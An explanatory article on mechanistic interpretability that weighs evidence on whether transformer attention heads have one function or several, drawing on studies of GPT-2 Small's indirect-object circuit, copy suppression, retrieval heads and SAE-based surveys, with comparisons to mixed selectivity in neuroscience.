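# Should interpretability assume that each attention head has one function? Evidence from language models and from mixed selectivity in the brain

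## What an attention head does and how it gets a label

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model. It moves information from some positions in a text to others. Even GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers such models, often summarise a head in a short label such as "induction head" or "name mover head". They then explain part of the model's behaviour as a chain of labelled heads passing information along. The explanation depends on the labels being accurate, and a label usually assumes that the head has one function. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is safe.

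### The residual stream and the head equations

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. At every token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. In each layer, the attention heads read from this vector and add to it, and then a block of artificial neurons called an MLP does the same, treating each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

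In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of everything the model's components have written to it so far, and it does no processing of its own. What one component writes stays there unless another cancels it. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream, so a researcher can study one head's contribution by itself.

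That contribution takes three steps. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$.

1. The head computes a value vector at each position: $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. At the receiving position $i$ it takes a weighted sum of those value vectors: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. It passes the result through an output matrix and adds it to the stream at $i$: $h_i = W_O r_i$.

The head's output at position $i$ is $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ takes from position $j$. In models like GPT-2, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and its weights add up to one. To compute the weights, the head forms a query vector $W_Q x_i$ at the receiving position and a key vector $W_K x_j$ at each source position. The scaled dot product of the query and each key is a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides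 each exponential by their sum.

Two of the four matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, form the QK circuit, which affects only where the head attends. The other two, $W_V$ and $W_O$, form the OV circuit, which affects only what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, the rest of the computation is then a linear function of the tokens.

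As a toy example, suppose the tokens are "Mary", "John" and "to", and four coordinates of the residual stream matter. The first is 1 if the token is "Mary", and the second is 1 if it is "John". The third adds to the logit for "Mary" as the next word, and the fourth adds to the logit for "John". The stream is then (1, 0, 0, 0) at "Mary", (0, 1, 0, 0) at "John" and (0, 0, 0, 0) at "to", with everything else about "to" held in other coordinates. Suppose also that $W_V$ keeps the first two coordinates, and that the query at "to" scores 2.08 against the key at "Mary" and 0 against the keys at "John" and "to". The exponentials of these scores are about 8, 1 and 1.

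| Source token | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2.08 | 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| John | 0 | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
| to | 0 | 0.1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The sum is (0.8, 0.1). If $W_O$ doubles it and places it in the last two coordinates, the head adds (0, 0, 1.6, 0.2) to the stream at "to", which raises the logit for "Mary" by 1.4 relative to "John". If only the QK circuit changes, so that "John" gets the high score, the head adds (0, 0, 0.2, 1.6). It still copies names, but now it favors "John". If instead the QK circuit stays the same and the sign of $W_O$ flips, the head attends to "Mary" as before but lowers the logit for "Mary".

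Real heads are much larger than this. Their value vectors often have 64 or 128 entries, and Elhage and colleagues remark that a head is in this sense "large" and therefore awkward to use for a job that moves very little information, such as noting whether a text is in the first person. A head has room for more than one job, but all its jobs must share one set of matrices, which has side effects. For example, a head in a one-layer model may help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". It copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were common in the one-layer models they analyzed.

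### From attention patterns to causal tests

The first labels came mostly from looking at attention weights. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys how researchers describe parts of models in words. It cites a 2019 study that sorted a translation model's heads into those that attend to neighbouring tokens, those that follow syntactic relations and those that focus on rare words. The survey itself introduces the attention head as a "specialist".

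In the toy example, two heads with identical attention weights had opposite effects, so a picture of where a head attends is weak evidence of what it does. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe experiments from 2019 that gave further reason for doubt. Drastic changes to attention weights could leave a model's prediction unchanged, and removing heavily attended tokens often made little difference. Researchers responded by intervening on the heads and observing the output.

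Ablation is the crudest way to test what a head does. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, or with its average over some set of texts, and measures how much worse the model does. The average is usually better, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the head's typical output. But using an average removes only what varies across the chosen texts, so the choice of texts partly determines what the experiment can detect.

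Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves one component's output, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that only registers that the text is in English would have no effect, because both prompts are in English.

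Putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly dismiss that head. If the job needs both heads, denoising only one changes nothing. A refinement called path patching changes only what one component sends to one chosen recipient, which separates direct from indirect influence.

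Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a result from any variant of patching supports claims about the model's behaviour only on the distribution of prompts used in the experiment. A label based on patching has the same limit, although its wording doesn't show it.

### How the heads of one circuit got their names

The best-known set of labels comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of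 about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They wanted to find a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that carries out this behaviour, and they worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits. For each head, they used path patching to replace its output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out because patching any one of them lowered the score sharply. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

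These heads attended from the last word to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this on the OV circuit alone. They fed it name tokens, as though the head were attending perfectly to each one, and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five predictions. It did in more than 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called the heads "name movers". Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had the same attention pattern but lowered the score of the name they attended to, like the toy head with its sign flipped. Wang and colleagues called these "negative name movers" and guessed that they hedge the model's predictions. Later work describes the function of 10.7 more generally as copy suppression.

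Path patching into the name movers' query vectors identified four earlier heads that help direct their attention to "Mary" and not to "John". Without the normal signal from these four heads, the name movers shifted attention towards the first "John". The four are called "S-inhibition heads" because they keep attention off the subject. Further experiments separated two signals in their output, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the identity signal.

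The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so the information that the name is a repeat must already be stored there. Wang and colleagues traced this information to two groups of heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first.

Elhage and colleagues had coined the name "induction head" a year earlier, in two-layer models, for heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. An induction head raises the probability of "B" after "A B … A". It depends on a "previous token head" in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token that came before. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 Small pass the standard test for induction, which uses repeated strings of random tokens. In the IOI circuit, however, later heads use their output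 mainly as a pointer to where "John" first appeared, rather than as a prediction of the next word. The label is correct, but it doesn't fully describe what these heads contribute.

| Label | Heads in GPT-2 Small | Role in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the token after the first "John" with what came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat |
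| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Signal the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are gone, a form of self-repair |

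When Wang and colleagues replaced everything except the MLPs and these 26 heads' roles with averages, the remaining circuit kept 87% of the original score. This is a good result for a first attempt at explaining a natural behaviour. But a search for the most damaging test found sets of heads whose removal from the circuit and from the whole model gave scores as much as 3.09 apart. The full model therefore contains routes to the answer that the circuit lacks.

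The evidence is also stronger for some labels than for others. The name movers passed a test of their OV circuit. Wang and colleagues did not have time for the corresponding check on the duplicate token heads, so they relied on attention patterns, including patterns on random tokens. Head 0.10 failed even that test. On ordinary web text it attends strongly to the current token, and it attends to an earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name, so they called it a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. Most of the name movers of all three kinds also affect next-token predictions on repeated strings of random tokens, where names have no special role, so the label "name mover" describes only what these heads did in sentences about two people and a gift.

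Despite all this, researchers still use the circuit as a reference point. Feldhus and Kopf note that IOI is now a standard task in a benchmark suite for circuit-finding methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI to study when GPT-2 Small gets the answer wrong.

### Polysemantic heads, superposition and mixed selectivity

Three terms recur in arguments about whether heads have one function, and people often run them together.

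A polysemantic head carries out two or more unrelated behaviours. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, for heads with "multiple unrelated roles". The term describes observed behaviour but does not specify its cause, and applying it requires a judgement about which behaviours are related.

Superposition is one possible cause. In this literature, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents one recognisable property, such as "this text is in French". A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a single decoding procedure can still recover each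 feature to a stated accuracy.

Units can respond to several features without superposition. For example, one feature might raise the activity of two neurons, while another raises the first and lowers the second. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so a change of axes recovers each feature without interference. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than the behaviour of neurons.

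In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several statistically independent variables and pure selectivity if it responds to one (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Mixed selectivity*). Suppose an animal sees lines that vary in orientation and contrast, an example from *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*. If a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a response to orientation and a response to contrast, its selectivity is mixed and linear. If it fires only for vertical lines at high contrast, no such sum can reproduce its activity, and its selectivity is mixed and nonlinear. The second neuron mixes variables, but the single label "fires for vertical lines at high contrast" still describes it well. So evidence that a unit mixes variables is not by itself evidence that it does unrelated jobs.

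There are three possible positions on what to expect of a head. The first is that a head has one function, and if it appears to do several unrelated things, nobody has yet found the description that covers them all. The second is that a head has several separable functions, each of which deserves its own label. The third is that mixing functions is useful because it lets simple readouts draw more distinctions, so the population is the right unit to explain. This position draws on neuroscientists such as Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), who describe prefrontal neurons as multitaskers that seem to join different ensembles in different contexts.

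## The case that a head has one function

A head has one function if it performs one operation, such as "find the earlier copy of this token and raise the probability of whatever came after it". The same operation can serve several tasks because it has different effects in different texts, so a researcher who studies several tasks may mistake one function for several.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

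The best example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, asked what the head does on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages that imitates GPT-2's training data. They concluded that it has one main role, which takes three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
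2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, including the correct "war".

The researchers first ablated the head across OpenWebText and ranked the predictions by how much the head had affected them. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model, and 80% of a sample of those predictions fitted the three steps.

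Next they tested the head's matrices. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, they used the OV circuit to compute how every logit would change if the head attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The result was similar on real text, where a token that the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

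To test the QK circuit, they gave the head a query representing a confident prediction of one token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the token instead of from a prediction of it. They needed this second test because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to read out predictions, so the head might simply have matched any token with itself.

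Both tests put the head in idealised conditions. McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation to measure how much of the head's behaviour on real text the mechanism explains. It removes everything the head does except the mechanism. It keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts as the next token, and from each of these it keeps only the part that lowers that token's logit. In the example, the head can still push "love" down after "and", but can do nothing else.

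They measured the damage by the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions under the ablation, which is zero if the two are identical. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ the average divergence when a constant replaces the head's whole direct effect on the output. The share of the effect explained is

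$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Restricting only where the head reads from preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. The mechanism explained the largest share of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

Copy suppression replaced two narrower descriptions of 10.7. In IOI sentences, the head is a negative name mover. On repeated strings of random tokens it looks like an induction head in reverse, since after "A B … A" it lowers the probability of "B", and researchers had described such "anti-induction" heads separately. Copy suppression would produce both behaviours, because in each case 10.7 suppresses the token that other heads predict, which is "Mary" for the name movers and "B" for the induction heads. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' signal to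 10.7 with one from sentences about three unrelated names, the head attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". They also found that 10.7 showed both behaviours more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small.

The two behaviours described by this head's older labels do not make it polysemantic, though someone who knew only those labels could reasonably have thought so.

### What the other 23.1% could be

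The unexplained 23.1% of the head's effect on the model's predictions need not come from a second function. Some of it is probably copy suppression that the ablation removed. The ablation lets the head suppress only the exact token it attends to, but the intact head often suppresses a related token even more, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons". In 42% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the same word. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description.

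Other checks support the copy-suppression label less strongly. One uses the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect on loss if helpful and harmful effects can cancel out, but only 45% if every change counts regardless of direction. The ablation also preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although 10.7 had the highest score. The right baseline for judging the 76.9% is therefore 50% or more, rather than zero.

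A stricter test recomputed the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments that included related words. McDougall and colleagues write that the result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". But in 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head had mostly attended to a capitalised word, and they suspect that the test was missing ordinary copy suppression of names. Their study establishes a main function for the head but does not settle whether it has another.

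Earlier studies had already noticed this head among the model's 144 because it pushed so consistently against the right answer, so it was not chosen at random. It can show that one description sometimes explains much of what a head does, but not how often this happens, and Kissane and colleagues later judged most heads in the same model to be polysemantic. Heads dedicated to suppression may also be unusual. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several correct answers, where a model must recall new answers and avoid repeating old ones. Most heads contributed moderately to both.

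### How suppressing heads form in training

McDougall and colleagues did not know why copy suppression develops. One of their guesses was that some heads learn to copy words naively, because a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and that other heads then learn to correct the errors this causes. They proposed testing this on saved copies of a model from different stages of training.

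*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, October 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each. Early in training, these models do worse than chance on IOI. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranks the correct name above the other one in only 31.7% of prompts, even though it is getting better at predicting text in general.

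The cause is partly a set of heads that copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that these heads read, the heads' output shifted towards the new name. They then traced the head that most suppressed the repeated name in the finished model back through training. At the low point, it barely attended to that name. A thousand steps later, as the model began to recover, it gave the name 85% of its attention.

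They also copied the head's matrices from the finished model into the same head of the early model and changed nothing else. This closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between the two models' scores.

| Pythia model | Suppressing head | Attention to repeated name, low point → end of training | Early model's score, before → after transplant | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 8.9 | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.75 → +0.85 | 35% |
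| 410M | 12.12 | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.70 → +1.88 | 68% |
| 1B | 11.0 | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.54 → +0.98 | 41% |

The score is the logit difference that Wang and colleagues used for IOI. Two GPT-2 models that another group had trained independently showed the same order of events, although the suppressing head differed between them. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes something similar in very small models that learn to sort lists. One head handled a shrinking part of the vocabulary and eventually switched to suppressing what the other head copied.

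Training produces specialised suppressors, and much of what they learn is stored in a single head's matrices. Dahiya and Blondin selected each head by its effect on one naming task, and their detailed account covers only that task, so it does not establish whether the heads do anything else. Even that task does not depend entirely on the suppressing head. Without the head's normal output, the finished models still preferred the correct name in 78% to 99% of prompts.

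### Head types that recur across models

If the same type of head appears in models with different sizes, designs and training data, it is unlikely to be an accident of one model. Induction heads were the earliest example. Elhage and colleagues studied them in two-layer models, and researchers have since found them in much larger ones.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes another type of head, which turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Gould and colleagues tested heads on eight kinds of ordered sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. For each token, they calculated what a head would write if it attended only to that token, and checked whether the next item in the sequence got a higher logit than any other item. They called a head a successor head if it passed this test for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia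 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The claim that successor heads have one function depends on a general description, "move one step along the sequence", which covers both days and numbers. Gould and colleagues traced this shared behavior to a shared representation of position. One feature, for instance, is present in "2", "32", "February" and "second". But they also describe successor heads as polysemantic and document other tasks that the same heads perform.

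Later work found that the type of head thought to continue such sequences is less uniform across models than it first appeared. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters, all of which continue the sequences correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidate heads attend mostly to the current token, as Gould and colleagues had described. Pythia does the task about as well, but its top candidate gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one.

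Retrieval heads, first described in 2024, find a relevant passage in a long text and copy from it. The standard test hides a "needle" sentence in a long document and asks about it. A head retrieves a needle token if, when the model outputs that token, the head attends to it in the document more than to any other token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it retrieves. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from this test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. Depending on the model, 41.5% to 57.6% of the retrieval heads appeared in all five languages.

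| Model | Attention heads | Retrieval heads in any language | Retrieval heads in all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 203 | 117 (57.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 183 | 84 (45.9%) |
| Phi-3.5 3B | 1,024 | 212 | 88 (41.5%) |

Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that find information in one language while the model answers in another. In Qwen2.5, only 2 of the 15 strongest such heads for English were among the 15 strongest ordinary retrieval heads. In Llama 3.1, disabling 25 of these cross-language heads cut accuracy on reasoning tests by an average of 37.3 points, while disabling 25 ordinary retrieval heads cut it by 19.5. "Retrieval" may therefore cover at least two kinds of head.

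The threshold for the label is also low. A head qualifies with a score of 0.01, which can mean that it picks out the right token only one time in a hundred. The strongest heads are far fewer and more consistent. In two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) finds that only a few heads retrieve strongly, almost all of them in the later half of the model, and that their scores barely change between documents.

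Researchers have also found heads that specialise by subject matter. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, searched Mistral-7B for heads whose output consists largely of country names. Reversing the sign of eight such heads, 0.8% of the total, damaged country answers more than other answers, while reversing randomly chosen heads had little effect. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports small sets of important heads for each of eight abilities, such as recall and logical reasoning, in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi models.

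All these searches start from a function and look for heads that perform it. They show that only a few heads matter for a given function. This is weaker than showing that a head has only a few functions, because the same head could rank near the top for several functions.

### The same heads on different tasks

A better test is to follow particular heads from one task to another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task in which the model reads about three coloured objects and must give the colour of one. Path patching showed that 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) were the same in both tasks. Duplicate token and induction heads detected the repeated word, and mover heads copied the answer, whether a name or a colour.

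The main difference was in the inhibition heads, which keep the movers away from the wrong name in IOI but gave no useful signal about colours. The model got 49.6% of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Forcing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and the movers attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The experimenters had to know the right answer to do this, so it is not a way to improve the model, but it shows that these heads have the same effect on the movers whether they attend to colours or to names.

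Merullo and colleagues picked the colour task because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for IOI, so 78% is not a typical overlap. For two less similar tasks, completing a range of years and naming capital cities, only 17% to 25% of the components were also in the IOI or colour circuits. The overlap between the IOI and colour tasks also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although half of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as movers or negative movers on the colour task.

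A recent example of a general function comes from a much larger model, Llama-70B. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how this model picks an item from a list, as in "find the fruit". They identified 79 heads whose query vector at the end of the prompt represents the condition, here "is a fruit". When they moved these queries into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list, the model chose the fruit in that list 86.3% of the time.

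The same heads, identified using objects, worked almost as well for people's professions (83.6%) and moderately well for nationalities (50.4%), but failed for rhymes (4.1%). Blocking these heads reduced the model's accuracy at picking items from 100% to 22.5%, while blocking 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. "Select the items that meet the condition" is therefore a good description of these heads, provided the condition concerns meaning.

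How well the description fits also depends on the form of the request. If the question comes before the list, the model mostly marks each matching item as it reads it instead, and transferring the queries has almost no effect. When the task is to count the matching items, blocking the filter heads for that task lowers accuracy only to 89.8%.

Overlap alone now looks like weaker evidence than it did in 2023. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five newer models and found heavy overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and school science questions. With one of its two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the overlap came from MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, all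 six circuits shared 17 components, only three of which were attention heads. One mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever tokens mattered for the task. That fits the idea of general-purpose heads, but three heads in one model are a small sample.

A head that appears in two circuits may also behave differently in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of the heads that represent a task are the same whether the prompt gives instructions or examples, and that these shared heads produce the same output in both cases. But when different tasks use the same head, its outputs often differ.

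In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (October 2026), Mohapatra and Bassett gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts that listed several facts and asked about one of them. They edited an early activation so that the models answered about a different fact, while the written question stayed the same. The same heads then responded to the new fact.

This result is consistent with the one-function view, since the heads could have been passing on the requested fact all along while the request changed. The effect on later heads is harder to reconcile with that view. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how changing one head's output alters a later head's output, both with and without the edit. In Gemma, the estimate for the matching condition predicted the later head's response with 53.6% less error than an average of the two estimates. In Qwen, the error was only 5.0% lower. For the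 Gemma heads, a label that gives only the operation therefore leaves out much of what determines a head's effect on later heads.

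## The case that most heads do several separable jobs

One head can do unrelated jobs because its attention score between two positions is a sum of contributions from many pairs of features, with one feature at the receiving position and one at the source. One pair might match the end of a word split across tokens with its beginning, and another a line break with the line break before it. A token is rarely both the end of a word and a line break, so the two pairs seldom interfere. If the OV circuit also writes the two results in different directions, later components can tell them apart. Someone who takes this view would give the head two labels and try to make each as precise as "copy suppression".

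### Head 1.4 of a four-layer model

An early example comes from a 2023 study of a small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Researchers studying the circuit this model uses to complete the documentation of Python functions noticed that head 1.4 did different things within the same prompt. In some places it acted as an induction head, and in others it attended to the last few tokens, like an imprecise previous token head.

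To find out what the head does in general, they took 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data. They recorded where the head attended from each position, which gave about 5 million rows of attention weights. They then wrote rules for a few simple behaviours and assigned a row to a behaviour if it accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. The head most often attended to a few previous tokens. The next largest groups were rows in which the head was inactive and rows that fitted none of the rules. When inactive, this head attended to the markers at the beginning and end of a text.

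Some of the unclassified rows followed a pattern. When the receiving token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows were unclassified. In many of these, the head attended to an earlier line break with a larger indentation. The researchers thought this behaviour explained most of the unclassified rows for these tokens, but they did not count the rows that showed it.

They tested whether the model depends on this behaviour, as well as on induction and attention to previous tokens. For each behaviour, they wrote prompts that resembled code in the training data and triggered that behaviour in the head at a known position. There they forced the head to attend only to the marker at the start of the text, so it could no longer fetch its usual information.

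| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Prompts | Correct top prediction, normal → redirected | Mean probability of correct token, normal → redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at other positions in the same prompts made little difference. The model therefore needs the head at the positions where the head shows each behaviour, although the model often answers correctly without the previous-token behaviour.

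The researchers chose prompts in which the behaviours occur, so these percentages measure how much the head matters on such prompts, not how often it matters. The intervention also changed only where the head attends. The head may copy the same kind of information from a different source in each of the three cases. If so, a defender of the one-function view could still look for a common description. The researchers wanted to know how the head implements the behaviours but made no meaningful progress. They showed that the model relies on three attention patterns in one head, but they did not show that the head has three separable mechanisms.

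### Saving parameters

They also suggested that a model would use one head for several jobs because this saves parameters. A head in GPT-2 Small has about 197,000 weights in its four matrices, whether it does one job or five. The designers fix the number of heads before training. If there are more useful jobs than heads, a model in which some heads do several jobs will predict text better than one in which each head does only one.

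If this explanation is right, each head in a smaller model should do more jobs. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, found some evidence of this in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. They tested each head's OV circuit on single tokens, as Gould and colleagues had done for successor heads, and compared the tokens it would promote with lists of word pairs for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital or an adjective and its comparative. A head counted as implementing a relation if the right answer was among the tokens it promoted most for at least 15% of the pairs. The cutoff was the top 10 tokens for most relations and models, and the top 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. Smaller models tended to have more relations on a single head.

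The six models come from four families and differ in many ways besides size, so this is only weak support for the explanation. A relation is also narrower than a job. A head that promotes both a country's capital and its language implements two relations, but "recalls facts about countries" would describe it well.

Elhelo and Geva's ablations provide evidence on whether such jobs can be separated. In one model, removing the heads for capitals cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero but barely changed accuracy on control tasks, which went from 89% to 90%. Removing the heads for comparatives cut accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20% and on the control tasks from 92% to 63%, so some of those heads probably do other work too.

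The only count of every head in a model comes from a small model. If heads have several roles mainly because this saves parameters, that count may overstate how common multi-role heads are in large models.

### All 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues tried to find out what every head in GPT-2 Small does. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, on the combined output of the heads in each layer. Each feature divides into 12 parts, one for each head in the layer, and the relative size of a part indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For every head, the team took the ten features with the largest share from that head. One team member then looked at the texts that activated these features and judged whether the features were related.

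| Judgement of a head's top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Clearly in two groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The 14 heads in the top row may each have a single function. They include head 8.1, which seems to copy prepositions, and head 6.9, whose top features all concern induction. The other 130 heads are the source of the commonly quoted figure that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do more than one job.

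That figure counts the eight heads with one or two odd features as polysemantic. If those heads each have a single function, the figure falls to 85%. In an earlier write-up of the survey, the team described 9% of heads as plausibly single-function and 5% as mostly so. Those percentages are rounded down and refer to the same 14 and 8 heads.

The paper gives the figure both as "about 90%" and as "at least 90%". The second wording assumes that any errors made the estimate too low. Kissane and colleagues argue that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second role, but a head whose ten examined features are all related might still have an unrelated eleventh. They looked at only ten features per head, from a dictionary of thousands, so a head with one prominent role and several minor ones could easily look simpler than it is.

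But a head with one function could also be mistaken for a polysemantic one. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may learn a spurious feature and that an annotator may miss what connects several real ones. The top ten features of head 5.10 all track the subject of the surrounding text and raise the probability of related words. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but the team admits that it could also be seen as a single-function "context" head. Such judgements were probably harder in some layers. When the team sampled 30 features from each layer, they could interpret 97% of them in layer 0 but only 60% in layer 8 and 63% in layer 11.

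The figure of about 90% therefore comes from one person's judgement of ten features per head, and it is less precise than it looks. A stricter or looser standard for what counts as related would change it, but only a much looser one would reclassify most of the 118 mixed heads as having one function.

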